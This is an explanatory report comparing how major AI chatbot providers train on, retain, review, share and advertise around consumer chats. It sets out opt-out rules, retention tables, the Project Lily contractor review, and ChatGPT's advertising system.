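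Christakis and the Stanford study together cover eight services. There is good evidence that six of them (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Copilot and Meta AI) train on consumer chats by default, but the evidence for Amazon's Nova and DeepSeek is incomplete. Christakis concludes that every major provider now does this, but his own table does not support the claim for DeepSeek, and the Stanford table does not support it for Amazon.

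### How Anthropic changed its default

Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats unless they had opted in or submitted feedback. This policy had been a selling point with people who cared about privacy. In August 2025 the company announced that it would start training on chats from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless the user opted out.

Existing customers saw a screen asking them to accept new terms by 28 September. It had a switch labelled "Help Improve Claude", and anyone who accepted the terms without turning it off agreed to training. New customers see the choice when they sign up. Christakis rates this as one of the more visible opt-outs he examined, and it is easier to find than a switch in a settings menu. But the switch was on by default, and the screen appeared when most people want to get back to what they were doing.

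The change applied to new chats and to earlier ones that a customer resumed after accepting the terms. The customer's current training setting applied to a resumed chat. Anthropic also keeps chats much longer for customers who allow training.

Christakis dates the switch to 2025, as do King and colleagues, so Incogni's date of July 2026 for the opt-out must be an error or refer to a later revision. A customer who chose Claude for its privacy rules in July 2025 would have had to notice one screen two months later to keep those rules.

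### What stays in after opting out

Companies tend to ask for permission to "improve" the model or the service. Christakis separates four activities that the word can cover:

- training future models on conversations;
- post-training, in which a company adjusts a trained model's behaviour, for example by rewarding the kind of reply that people prefer;
- building safety classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests and abuse;
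- analysing how people use the product, fixing faults and developing features.

These activities affect a user's privacy in different ways. The first two can put a user's words into a model, but counting how many people upload spreadsheets does not. Users cannot tell from a single switch marked "improve" which of the four it turns off, and it usually does not turn off all of them. Most providers keep the right to use conversations for safety and security after someone opts out. Anthropic discloses that if its classifiers flag a conversation, it may still use that conversation to improve its internal safety models. Christakis suggests separate choices for training, product analysis and safety. The safety choice would probably have to be an explanation instead of a switch, since few people would expect a provider to let abusers opt out of abuse detection.

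Feedback buttons create another exception, which is easier to trigger by accident. If a ChatGPT user who has turned training off asks twenty questions about her divorce, then asks for a soup recipe and clicks the thumbs-up under it, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. xAI has the same rule for Grok. OpenAI discloses the exception on its page about training, and xAI does so on a help page but not beside the setting. Google's strictest arrangement for Gemini also requires the user to avoid sending feedback.

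A company can defend this rule on the grounds that someone who clicks the button has chosen to send feedback, and that a developer often needs the earlier messages to see why a reply was good or bad. But a thumbs-up looks like a comment on one reply. Christakis wants the account setting to take priority or, failing that, a clear notice before the click counts as permission. The Stanford study read 28 documents closely but did not record this exception. Its table of training sources lists OpenAI as "Not Specified" for user feedback, although Christakis found that OpenAI states the exception explicitly.

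Opting out also applies only from the day a user does it. A model's knowledge is stored in billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time, so the company cannot find and reverse the changes that came from one person's chats. Anthropic tells users that opting out may not affect training runs already under way or models it has already trained.

### Why providers want the chats

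Providers want chats partly because other text is running short. According to King and colleagues, developers have admitted that they have already collected as much English-language text from the web as they can. More websites now block the programs that collect it, so developers have begun paying publishers and other companies for licences. A popular chatbot gives its owner a supply of new text that competitors cannot copy.

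The companies say that training on chats benefits all users. OpenAI tells users that allowing it "makes ChatGPT better for you and everyone who uses it". Microsoft argues that varied conversations help Copilot serve different regions, languages and cultures. King and colleagues see OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", as an attempt to make users feel guilty about refusing.

The companies' argument has some merit, because real conversations contain misunderstandings and unusual requests that a company's own testers would not think of. But neither company gives a figure for how much its models gain, so users cannot weigh the benefit against the risk. A company can also build a strong chatbot without training on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic competed with OpenAI and Google for more than two years without doing so, and Apple does not train its models on users' data. Providers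 normally exclude business customers' data unless those customers agree, so the practice mostly affects consumers.

### How many users know they have a choice

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 61 (28.9%) knew they could opt out of training, and only 15 (7.1%) had done so. The paper states that three-quarters of those who knew had not opted out, but gives the count as 41 of 61, which is two-thirds. The 41 is probably a slip for 46, since 61 minus 15 is 46, or three-quarters of 61.

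The researchers also showed participants an invented settings page and asked what turning off training would do. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would stop using their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought that the setting would remove what the model had learned from them, which providers cannot do at present, and 10% thought that it would do nothing.

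Low awareness does not fully explain why so few people opt out. Participants in the UK survey were less worried about training than about any of the other nine scenarios, which included a data leak and a chatbot tricking someone into revealing bank details. About 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned about training. The answers may depend on what people imagine the chats contain. The UK survey asked about chat history in general, but Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which fewer than 29% accepted the use of health information for training.

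Grosse and Ebert found less awareness in their larger survey, run in June and July 2024. Of the 906 weekly users, 53.8% did not know whether companies could train on their chats, 35.8% knew that they could, and 10.5% believed that companies did not. Most (76.5%) were unsure whether they could opt out, and 14.1% knew that they could.

In the survey by Malki and colleagues, by contrast, 75.8% had already heard that companies might train on chats, about twice the share in the 2024 survey. Much of the gap is probably due to how the question was asked. Malki and colleagues defined model training at the start, then described a company training on a user's chats and asked participants whether they had heard of this before. People recognise a practice more easily when someone has just described it, and some may not like to admit that it is new to them. More importantly, most users in both surveys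 did not know they could opt out.

Christakis twice cites a figure that 76% of chatbot users lack a basic understanding of the privacy risks, crediting it once to Malki and colleagues and once to *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024). Only the second credit is correct. The nearest number in the paper by Malki and colleagues is the 75.8% who had heard about training, which is close to the opposite.

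Ive and colleagues studied 41 people, mostly students and staff from computer-science circles at a university, who talked to a chatbot the researchers had built. The abstract gives a figure of 76% that does not appear in the results. The only sensible way to derive it is to add the 32% of participants who took no steps to protect their privacy when chatting to the 44% who took a limited number, so it would measure what people did rather than what they understood. The abstract also gives 27% as the share who did not understand how providers handle data, but in the results 27% is the share who mentioned that chatbots store and use it. The sample is also too small and specialised to support a claim about chatbot users in general.

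### Testing an opt-out from outside

Neither King and colleagues nor Christakis tested whether companies train on the chats of people who opt out. Analyzing network traffic cannot show this either, because the provider receives the chat whatever the setting.

The finished model might contain evidence of the chats used to train it, because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text. Christakis describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Yale gave commercial models the opening of a passage from a novel and asked them to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book with high accuracy, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Private chats are much harder to recover, because a famous novel is likely to appear many times in the training data and the researchers already had the book to check against. Google's own tests on the Gemini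 2 models found no personal information in the output that it classified as memorised, within the limits of its detection method.

A tester could get round part of the difficulty by writing the private text herself. The technique is called membership inference, and it uses the fact that a model usually finds text it was trained on more predictable than similar text it has never seen. The test might go like this:

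1. Write several thousand invented sentences in pairs, so that the two sentences in a pair are equally natural and describe equally fictional events.
2. Choose one sentence from each pair at random. Type half of the chosen sentences into accounts with training on and the other half into accounts with training off. Keep their partners off the internet altogether.
3. Wait for the provider to release a model that it trained after the chats took place.
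4. Measure which sentence in each pair the new model finds more predictable.

If the model was not trained on any of the sentences, it should prefer the typed one in about half the pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A result above roughly 53% from the accounts with training off would therefore suggest that the provider had trained on chats it had promised to leave out. Averaging over many pairs can reveal an effect too weak to show up in any one sentence.

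The accounts with training on serve as a control for interpreting a negative result. If the model shows no preference for their sentences either, the test has failed to detect training that the provider says it may do, so it gives no evidence about the other accounts. This outcome is quite likely, because a provider may train on only a sample of chats, remove duplicated text, or filter out odd passages. It may also not let outsiders see the probability the model assigns to a sentence, in which case the tester would have to rely on asking for completions, a much less sensitive method. The test would also miss a company that used the opted-out chats to train a safety classifier, because the chatbot itself would not be trained on the sentences.

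An outside test could therefore catch a serious breach but could not easily show that a company had complied. Someone with access to the company's systems could check much more easily, by searching the training data for chats from accounts that had opted out.

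## How long chats are stored and what deletion does

Turning off training can change how long a provider keeps a chat. Google keeps a Gemini chat for 18 months by default while "Keep Activity" is on, but for 72 hours while it is off. Anthropic may keep an extra copy of a Claude chat for up to five years if the user allows training. OpenAI applies the same retention rule to saved ChatGPT conversations whether or not the user allows training.

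### Why one service has several retention periods

A provider stores a conversation in several places, and each copy has its own deletion deadline. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the screen at once, but the provider may take weeks to erase it from its databases and backups. The provider also keeps a copy of a temporary chat for a while, which it may need to investigate abuse or recover from a system failure.

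Providers keep other copies of a chat for reasons unrelated to the user's chat history. Google disconnects a Gemini chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, and the reviewed copy has its own deletion deadline. When a safety classifier flags a chat, the provider may keep the text for years and the classifier's score for even longer. Anything a model learned from training on the chat remains for as long as the company uses the model.

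The deadlines also start from different events. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for a deleted chat starts when the user deletes it, however old the chat is. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years but does not specify whether that period starts with the chat or with the review.

### The periods that providers state

Most of the retention periods that researchers reported in 2025 and early 2026 still match the providers' own pages. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in October, the default is automatic deletion after 18 months, which users can change to 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Reviewed chats stay for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. Google keeps some other data, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until that person deletes their Google account.

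OpenAI keeps saved chats until the user deletes them. According to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, it then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and chats it must keep longer for security or legal reasons. It gives no maximum period for either.

According to Anthropic's *Can you delete data sent via Claude?*, conversations remain available in the user's history, and the 30-day storage period applies after the user deletes them. This corrects the usual account, in which chats are stored for 30 days unless the user allows training. Christakis reported that allowing training extends storage from 30 days to five years. In October 2025 Anthropic stated that it kept the chats of people who refused training in its back-end storage for up to 30 days, which, read literally, would mean that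 their conversations disappear after a month.

By July 2026 Anthropic had removed the confusing sentence from *How long do you store my data?*. An undeleted Claude chat therefore has no fixed deletion date, even with training off. The removal may have corrected bad wording without changing any practice. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a log of changes to the main policy, has no entry for the removal, probably because the sentence was on a help page.

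If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of their chats in its training systems for up to five years. Anthropic (2025) announced this period together with the new training default, and the company later moved the deadline for accepting the new terms to 8 October 2025. It keeps feedback for five years, down from the ten years it stated in July 2024. It still keeps flagged chats for up to two years and safety scores for up to seven, as it did then.

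Microsoft stores Copilot conversations for 18 months by default, and users can delete them sooner. xAI promises to delete Grok conversations within 30 days of a user's request unless it needs them for legal, compliance or safety purposes, according to the policy text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

### One health question, kept in five ways

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 someone asks a chatbot how much alcohol is dangerous with a prescribed antidepressant. The table shows how long each copy of the chat could last under the providers' stated rules.

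| What happens to the question | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user saves it with training on | Until the user deletes it; no stated limit for a de-identified copy | Until 1 June 2028; up to 3 years for a reviewed copy | Until the user deletes it; up to 5 years for a de-identified training copy |
| The user has training off | Until the user deletes it | 72 hours, to 4 December 2026 | Until the user deletes it |
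| The user asks it in a temporary chat | Up to 30 days, to 31 December 2026 | 72 hours, to 4 December 2026 | 30 days, to 31 December 2026 |
| The user saves it and deletes it on 2 December | By 1 January 2027, unless OpenAI has already de-identified it | Google explains erasure times on a separate page; up to 3 years for a reviewed copy | By 1 January 2027 in the main storage |
| A safety filter flags it | Longer than 30 days if security requires it; no figure | Longer if security requires it; up to 3 years if a reviewer reads it | Up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for the score, to December 2033 |

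The last row can apply along with any of the others. A filter might mistake a question about dangerous doses for a plan to harm someone, and Anthropic's retention page contains no exception for incognito chats. A question the user expected to disappear by New Year could therefore remain on Anthropic's servers until the end of 2028. The page also does not mention telling users when a filter flags their chats.

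It is unclear what happens to the de-identified training copy of a Claude chat when the user deletes the chat. Christakis writes that deletion overrides the longer retention period. Anthropic promises that a deleted chat "will not be used to train future models" but does not explicitly promise to erase the de-identified copy.

To keep even this narrower promise, Anthropic must be able to match the copy in its training systems to the chat the user deleted. A copy that can be matched is not fully anonymous, at least to Anthropic, but without a match Anthropic may train on a chat it promised to leave out. OpenAI avoids this problem by exempting de-identified chats from deletion. The exemption is easier to carry out but gives the user less control, and it relies on de-identification, which works poorly on conversations.

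### What a temporary chat changes

A temporary chat has a deletion deadline from the start. On ChatGPT and Claude the limit is 30 days, the same as for a saved chat that the user deletes the same day. The main advantages are that the provider doesn't train on the chat or add it to memory, and that the user doesn't have to remember to delete it. On Gemini, a temporary chat also reduces storage from the default 18 months to three days.

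After closing a temporary chat on ChatGPT or Claude, the user can no longer open it, but the provider can keep its copy for the rest of the 30-day retention period. Grok's Private Chat works similarly. In its *Consumer FAQs*, xAI promises to delete these conversations from its systems within 30 days, during which the user cannot see them.

ChatGPT and Claude have different rules for temporary chats. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a temporary chat can still use facts the service remembers about the user, unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. The user can also save it as a regular conversation, which then follows the account's normal training setting. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude doesn't use its memory in an incognito chat but can still see the user's profile preferences, and the user cannot save the chat.

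The 30-day deadline does not apply to other companies. If someone uses a temporary chat with a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) that sends data to an outside service, that service may keep the data for longer and use it for other purposes.

Sending feedback can also extend how long chats are kept. If a Gemini user turns off "Keep Activity" and then sends feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files, and keeps reviewed material for up to three years instead of the usual 72 hours.

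### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a conversation may not delete the files in it. If someone uploads a hospital letter to ChatGPT, the service can save a separate copy in a section called Library or Space. Deleting the chat leaves that copy in place until the user deletes it there too. Files in a ChatGPT project stay until the user deletes the file or the project.

Some actions that look like deletion leave the data in place. Archiving a ChatGPT conversation only moves it out of the main list. OpenAI warns that disconnecting an app, such as an email account, stops future access but leaves the data in conversations that already used it. Google similarly warns that deleting a Gemini chat doesn't delete information that Gemini has already passed to a connected Google service or outside company, which keeps it under its own policy.

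Google also keeps reviewed Gemini chats after users delete their activity because, it says, the chats are no longer connected to their accounts. Disconnecting the chats protects users from reviewers who might otherwise see whose chats they are reading, but it also means users can't delete a reviewed chat, even if its text identifies them.

Deleting a chat, like opting out, does not change models that the provider has already trained. To limit what a future model learns, a user has to delete the chat or opt out before the provider trains on it, and providers do not announce when they will start a training run.

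### What "indefinitely" means

King and colleagues found that some of the six American companies they studied keep chat data "indefinitely". Other studies give fixed periods for some of the same services. The findings differ partly because King and colleagues used policies as of May 2025, before Anthropic introduced its five-year period, and partly because writers use "indefinitely" for quite different situations.

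ChatGPT and Claude keep a saved chat until the user deletes it, so a forgotten conversation can remain for decades. OpenAI's page describes automatic deletion for workspaces run by organisations, but not for individual accounts. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude one health question a week would have about 260 stored after five years. Gemini deletes old chats automatically by default, so the same person would never have more than about 78 stored there. If a Gemini user turns off automatic deletion, chats are stored until the user deletes them.

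Indefinite storage can also mean that a company may keep data after the user asks for it to be deleted. The current rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok do not allow this for ordinary chats, but they do allow it, with no fixed limit, in certain cases, such as de-identified data at OpenAI and Anthropic, and chats that the companies need for legal or safety reasons. These exceptions are the more serious form of indefinite storage, because users can delete their saved chat history themselves.

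The most open-ended retention terms give a purpose but no time limit. Anthropic keeps personal data for as long as "reasonably necessary" for the purposes in its policy, and Google keeps some data longer for "legitimate business or legal purposes". Such wording is not automatically unlawful, because the GDPR lets a company give the criteria for deciding a retention period when it cannot give the period itself. But the company applies those criteria in private, so a user reading "reasonably necessary" cannot tell whether it will keep a record for a month or ten years.

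The general phrase matters less when a company also lists specific periods, as Anthropic does for flagged chats, scores and feedback. A user or regulator can then at least compare the stated maximum with what the company does, whereas the general phrase alone sets no deadline.

### Do the reasons for keeping chats hold up?

Providers say they need stored chats to detect abuse. This is a good reason to keep some chats for a short time, because harmful use may become visible only over several conversations, and an investigator needs to read the text before banning someone, but it does not explain how long providers keep them. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours to protect its services and the public, while OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days for safety. This difference does not prove that 30 days is excessive, since Google may keep suspicious chats longer under its security exception.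 But none of the providers' retention pages shows how often a stored copy was useful after the first three days.

Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping user data for 30 days to support its safety work, even for several customers with zero data retention agreements. The change has some logic, since stronger models can do more damage if misused, but it also shows that a provider can change a retention rule based on its own judgement of the risk.

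The longest safety retention periods are the hardest to assess. A score reveals less than the conversation, and a company may need old scores to recognise people who return after a ban. But Anthropic's page doesn't explain why it needs to keep scores for seven years, or whether they stay linked to the user's name. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the previous version. The July policy includes using flagged chats to "advance AI safety research", as well as for enforcement and improving safety filters.

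Legal duties are a stronger reason to keep chats because the company has no choice. A court order required OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI reported that this duty ended on 26 September 2025. But such duties apply to particular records for a particular time, so they can justify an exception to a deletion deadline but not having no deadline at all. Google's phrase "legitimate business or legal purposes" is broader, because a company can decide for itself what counts as a business purpose.

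People return to old conversations, which they can do only if the provider stores them, so continuity is the reason for storage that users are most likely to welcome. It justifies keeping the visible history, but not the copies that users cannot open, such as reviewed chats, training copies and closed temporary chats. It also doesn't require a provider to keep everything by default. Google and Microsoft already combine a history with an 18-month limit, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer individuals the same choice.

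### What nobody outside has verified

None of these studies tested whether a provider erases a chat by its stated deadline. A user can confirm that a deleted chat is gone from the history, but the chat was also stored elsewhere, and network traffic analysis cannot show what happens on the provider's servers.

In July 2026 SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, faced criticism over its coding tool, Grok Build. In one test, the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios. Elon Musk promised in response that the company would delete all data users had uploaded up to then and that "Zero anything whatsoever will remain". Only the company or someone with access to its servers can check the deletion, whereas a tester can measure an upload because the data leaves the user's computer. The promise was broader than the policy for Grok chats, which lets the company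 keep deleted data for legal, compliance and safety reasons.

People in Europe could partly test deletion by using their right of access, which lets them ask a company for a copy of their personal data. A tester could type an invented medical history into a chatbot, delete the chat, wait 31 days and then request their data. If the copy included the invented history, the company would have missed its deletion deadline or used one of its exceptions.

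The tester would learn much less from a reply without the history, because the provider chooses which systems to search and might leave out a de-identified copy that it no longer links to the account. A company could also erase the chat a few weeks late but before it replied. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows one month for a reply under the GDPR, and up to two more for complex requests.

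## Human reviewers, vendors, advertising and memory inside the service

While a provider stores a chat, its staff, contractors, suppliers and advertising software may all use it, even if the provider truthfully promises that it does not sell user data.

### Who reads chats

All five providers that Christakis compared reserve the right to let people read consumer chats. Someone may read a chat because a safety classifier flagged it, because the user sent feedback or asked for support, or because the company is checking the quality of its replies. Anthropic also runs software that summarises the conversations across a person's whole account, since some abuse, such as an organised influence campaign, shows up only across many chats.

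The table shows what the providers disclosed as of 23 February 2026.

| Service | Stated reasons for review | Stated protection | Where users find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Improving the service, enforcing rules, investigating misuse, support | Confidentiality agreements for staff and contractors | Mostly policies and help pages |
| Gemini | Improving Google's AI models, safety, handling feedback | Google disconnects the chat from the user's account | A bold warning in the Gemini privacy hub |
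| Claude | Safety and abuse; improvement, depending on settings and feedback | Anthropic removes the link to the user ID | Mostly help pages |
| Grok | Improving the model, investigating misuse, legal duties | Only "authorized personnel" have access | Help pages and policy |
| DeepSeek | Security and operations, in general terms | Only authorised staff have access, when necessary | Policy |

Google gives the most direct warning about human review, asking Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The warning is in the privacy hub on Google's help site, which someone can use Gemini for years without opening, though Christakis describes it as a warning in the interface and treats it as the benchmark for other companies. A warning also does not release Google from its own duties. The task force that EU privacy regulators set up to examine ChatGPT concluded in 2024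 that a company may not pass its legal responsibility to users by telling them to be careful what they type.

Providers usually say that human reviewers see only some chats, but they rarely explain how those chats are selected, and users generally cannot find out whether theirs were. Christakis suggests notifying users when a chat goes to a reviewer or, failing that, giving them a log of who had access and why. A notice would be easy to send after a routine quality check but harder to justify in an abuse investigation, where it would warn the person being investigated.

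Google keeps some details with a reviewed Gemini chat, such as the user's language, device type and location information. Google and Anthropic use automatic filters to remove personal details, though such filters work poorly on conversations.

### Project Lily

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which used leaked internal documents and real prompts to show how OpenAI uses its right to review chats. People were reading ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and some of the conversations contained sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) described the scale of the review. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), OpenAI says the chats are anonymised but acknowledges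 that some sensitive information may remain visible.

The leak shows that OpenAI has contractors review real conversations, which its policy alone cannot establish. It does not show that OpenAI broke its own rules, because the company had already disclosed that contractors may review chats to improve the service. OpenAI's acknowledgement also provides evidence from a provider for the general point about de-identification.

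The chance that a contractor reads any one person's chat is probably small. If 300 contractors each read 100 randomly chosen chats a day, five days a week, they would read 7.8 million chats a year. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so about one user in 150 would have a chat read each year. The workload figures are guesses, and a company that wants to improve how its model handles difficult conversations would not choose chats at random.

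Constantin also raises the legal question of who must tell users about the review. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects people's data must tell them how it is used, so OpenAI cannot leave this to the contractors' employers. But the GDPR allows a privacy notice to list categories of recipients instead of names, so a policy that mentions contractors may be enough, even if few users would take it to mean hundreds of people reading chats.

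### Vendors and the promise not to sell

Providers rely on other companies to host their data, analyse how people use the product, process payments, answer support requests and check for abuse. Christakis cites a NordVPN analysis that found at least six kinds of people or systems could have access to ChatGPT conversations. Some of these, such as an organisation's own administrators or police with a valid legal order, could have access only in particular cases.

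All five providers promise in some form not to sell personal data. Most of the promises follow the wording of American state laws. Under the CCPA, a sale is a transfer to a third party in return for money or something else of value, so a support firm that reads a chat under contract, only to answer the user's complaint, has not bought anything. Christakis regards the promises as genuine because they prevent a provider from handing chats to a company that wants them for its own business. Users cannot learn from them how many suppliers can read a chat.

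Suppose ChatGPT gives someone a garbled answer about her tax debts and she reports the fault. Her message may go to a support system run by another company, possibly with the conversation attached. This does not break the promise not to sell data, but she does not know whether the support system keeps a copy or when that copy will be deleted. Christakis found that providers tend to list categories such as "service providers" without specifying which of them see readable chats. It is also often unclear whether staff who test new features see the text itself or only statistics.

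American law has a separate category, "sharing", for transfers that let companies target advertising using a person's activity across different businesses. In February 2026 OpenAI stated that it neither sold personal data nor shared it in this sense. By August its position had changed. OpenAI now says on a help page that, to advertise its own products, it gives selected social networks and advertising platforms cookie identifiers, internet addresses, and hashed email addresses and phone numbers. It also tells them, for example, whether someone has signed up for the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges that this counts as sharing under some state laws. It does not pass on conversations or uploaded files, and users can opt out under "Marketing Privacy" in their settings.

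Hashing turns an email address into a string of characters that can't be directly converted back. The same address always produces the same string, however, so a social network that already has a person's address can hash its own copy and find the match. Allowing this match is the purpose of sharing the hash. OpenAI is right that the string does not directly show a person's identity, but a partner with the same address on file can still identify the person.

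### When the chatbot belongs to a larger family of products

Gemini can use information from Gmail, Google Docs, Photos, Calendar and YouTube, and it may send a user's precise location to Google Maps to answer a question. Some of these connections work automatically. Google warns that the data may concern sensitive subjects such as race, religion and health, and says it uses the data to create "personal insights" about users and their relationships.

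A vendor such as a cloud host acts on the provider's instructions, but Google Maps or YouTube may use the data it receives for its own purposes and under its own rules. Christakis points out that the legal limits on data processors may therefore not fully apply to such services. Someone who asks Gemini for the nearest dialysis clinic may have to read two sets of rules to learn what happens to the question.

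The policy that covers a Grok conversation depends on where it takes place. In the standalone Grok app, xAI's policy applies, and xAI promises not to sell personal information, share it for targeted advertising or use it for marketing. On the social network X, which xAI bought in March 2025, X's policy still applies, and X may share both its own data and Grok conversations with xAI.

Meta goes furthest in linking its chatbot to its other products. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, the company can use conversations with Meta AI, including some interactions through its smart glasses, to personalise content and advertisements across its services. Meta says it does not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health, politics and religion, to personalise advertisements. This protection depends on how well its software recognises such subjects.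 For example, someone who asks for halal restaurants reveals something about their religion even though the conversation is not about religion.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising "a last resort" for the company. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on the Free and Go plans. Christakis cites reports that the company lost close to $8 billion in 2025 and that only about 5% of its weekly users were paying. Altman argues that advertising lets OpenAI offer AI to billions of people who cannot afford a subscription.

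ChatGPT shows advertisements below its replies and, since October, while it generates an image. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes an auction among advertisers and a custom language model that works out what a user wants over several turns of the conversation. OpenAI states that the advertising system is separate from the chat model and does not influence its answers.

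According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system always uses the current conversation and basic context, such as general location and language, to choose advertisements. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memory and the advertisements the person has clicked or hidden. Christakis found that personalisation was on by default in the American test. Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reported at the end of August that OpenAI would ask people to opt in first. The article does not name a country, so it may describe places where advertising arrived later rather than a change to the American default. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

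ChatGPT users have two switches, "Personalize ads" and "Past chats and memory". OpenAI promises that if a user turns off only the second, remembered facts will play no part in advertising. But it also lists personalised replies among the signals for personalised advertisements. If ChatGPT remembers that a user has a toddler and mentions it in a reply about holidays, the advertising system could pick up the fact from the reply. OpenAI doesn't explain how it prevents this. Turning off "Personalize ads" is safer, although advertisements based on the current chat will continue.

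People can also avoid advertisements by using temporary chats or subscribing to the Plus or Pro plan. Free users can choose a version without advertisements, but they get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation. OpenAI does not show advertisements to users it identifies as under 18. It identifies them partly by predicting their age from how they use the service.

OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. But Christakis noted in February that OpenAI had made no explicit commitment to keep sensitive information out of its profiles, and its help page still contained none in October. If someone discusses her depression on Monday and asks for weekend trip ideas on Thursday, no advertisement will appear near Monday's chat, but the published rules do not clearly rule out using that chat to select Thursday's advertisements.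 Meta's stated rule is stronger on this point because it limits which conversations Meta uses for personalisation.

The EU's Digital Services Act would not allow such a use, because it forbids online platforms to show advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, even with the user's consent. EU regulators have also spent years challenging the choice Meta offers between personalised advertisements and a paid subscription. OpenAI's design avoids part of that dispute, since free users can refuse personalisation and keep using the service.

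### What advertisers can do

For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*, Cox (2026) bought two advertisements in ChatGPT to see the advertising system from the buyer's side. Both ads told readers that OpenAI hires people to read chats. Advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 in February, but within eight months OpenAI had opened the system to much smaller buyers.

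Cox could describe the conversations in which the advertisements should appear, and asked to reach people with questions about privacy or current technology. OpenAI treats such descriptions as hints and does not match them exactly. Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users. An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to target the people on a list. Lists with fewer matches can only be used to exclude people. OpenAI told Cox that it deletes the uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours.

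The minimum makes it hard to single out one person, and OpenAI's *Set up custom audiences for your campaign* states that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched. But the lists complicate OpenAI's explanation to users that it selects advertisements with "information that stays within ChatGPT", because a clinic's mailing list, for example, comes from outside. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, the independent researcher Buchodi (2026) also found that OpenAI's code on advertisers' websites can link visits there to a ChatGPT account.

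OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses, only totals such as views and clicks. An advertiser could still infer the subject of a chat from a click without OpenAI breaking that promise. It could aim one advertisement at conversations about debt and another at conversations about holidays, and give each its own web address. When someone arrives through the first address and fills in a form, the advertiser has a name and can reasonably guess that the chat was about debt. The guess may be wrong, because advertisements are only loosely matched to conversations.

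Cox's test is good evidence of the tools that OpenAI offers to buyers. It does not show how often OpenAI uses lists to match advertisements to people, or how much past chats affect which advertisements people see. Researchers could study the effect of past chats with pairs of new accounts. For a month, they would discuss scuba diving on one account in each pair and gardening on the other. They would then ask the same neutral question on both accounts and compare the advertisements across many pairs.

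### Promises to stay free of advertising

Christakis also recorded what OpenAI's rivals were promising in February 2026. Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of advertisements and spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign to make the point. It added that it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit this approach. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in January that there were "no plans whatsoever" for advertisements in Gemini. In his view, a personal assistant has to give recommendations that users can trust to be unbiased.

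These statements differ in strength. Anthropic made a commitment but left itself room to change it, which fits a business that earns its money from subscriptions and company contracts. Google described its plans at the time. The trade magazine Adweek had reported in December 2025 that Google was telling advertisers to expect advertisements in Gemini during 2026, which Google denied. In August 2026, Axios listed Google with Meta and OpenAI as companies exploring advertising on their chatbots. Google also stated that it did not use Gemini conversations to show advertisements, which is different from promising to keep advertisements out of Gemini.

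Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, but xAI disclosed no advertisements inside Grok the following February. DeepSeek says it does not use personal data for targeted advertising, but Christakis found too little detail in its documents to judge its commercial plans.

Christakis also reports, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, that only 5% of respondents to the Consumer Reports survey accepted the sale or sharing of health information for purposes that affect them, such as targeted advertising. In the same survey, 45% thought that chatbot companies should never store this information.

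### Memory

Memory brings together facts from many conversations, which makes more information available for advertising and human review. Christakis calls it an emerging "fifth boundary" of privacy, alongside training, review, advertising and data sharing, but did not study what the companies' memory systems contain. The concern about memory is therefore based on how the feature works rather than on measurements of what it has stored.

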